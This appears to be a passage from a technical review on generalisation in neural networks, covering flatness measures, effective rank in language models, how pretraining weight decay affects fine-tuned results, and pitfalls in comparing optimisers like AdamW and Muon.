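The evidence that flatness predicts generalisation is mixed. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes a good correlation between sharpness measures and generalisation, but warns that rescaling can manipulate crude definitions of sharpness. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly on some synthetic tasks. The Fisher-Rao norm has greater invariance, but this added little predictive power in Liang and colleagues' test on true and random labels.

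A related measure has also proved unreliable in language models. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models of 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns final signals into vocabulary scores. Better models tended to have a higher rank, but some with nearly the same loss differed in rank by a factor of two. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected the rank, so comparisons between models with different settings can be misleading. Some of the smallest models, trained with low decay, performed well despite a very low rank but deteriorated badly when the researchers stored their weights at lower precision.

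### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Language models trained in a single pass over their data overfit little, so two models with the same training loss perform almost equally well on similar text. Any remaining difference between them has to appear on other data or after further training.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned models that differed only in the weight decay λ used in pretraining. The table shows which tested λ gave the lowest validation loss and which gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

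| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | λ for lowest loss | λ for best fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the validation losses were 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. Both models with higher losses did better after fine-tuning than the model with λ = 0.1. Stronger decay kept its advantage when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and decay in fine-tuning. They warn that a lower pretraining loss may matter more for much larger models or much longer training.

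The reason for the advantage is less clear. Stronger decay reduced overfitting and also made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's sentiment or topic from the model's internal signals. Han and colleagues suggest that lower-rank attention may also help by keeping the model from fitting noise. Their rank measurements only partly support this, because the value-projection rank in the Llama-2 models barely changed over the range where results improved. The fall in query-key rank could have contributed, but no experiment varied the rank alone.

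Weight decay has a more traditional role when training repeats its data. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, which found that larger weight decay improves pretraining loss over several passes through the data. This is consistent with the Gaussian-prior formula λ = 1/(Nσ²), under which the L2 penalty should be ten times stronger with a tenth as many distinct examples and the same prior on the weights. The formula is only a rough guide for AdamW.

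### Comparing optimisers at equal loss

Muon speeds up pretraining, but its finished models show no clear advantage in Wen, Hall and colleagues' benchmark scores or in Li, Gai and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the optimiser's geometry, because changing the optimiser also changes what the decay setting does. With λ = 0.1, AdamW and Muon limit different properties of a weight matrix and turn the weights by different angles at each step. Han and colleagues found that varying λ under AdamW alone changed the fine-tuned results, so a difference between AdamW and Muon could come from decay.

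Weight decay can also change the size of an optimiser's apparent advantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation or augmentation, and Gauss-Newton K-FAC beat SGD by 0.65 points without decay and 4.94 points with it. Setting λ = 0 for every optimiser does not make the comparison neutral either, because the weights then grow and the angle by which each update rotates them changes at a rate that depends on the optimiser.

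A better test would pretrain models with AdamW, Muon and SOAP at several decay strengths, choose checkpoints with the same validation loss, and tune the fine-tuning settings separately for each. It would also record the size of the weights and how far they turn per step. If the optimisers still gave different results after fine-tuning when these quantities were similar, the difference would be much harder to attribute to weight decay.
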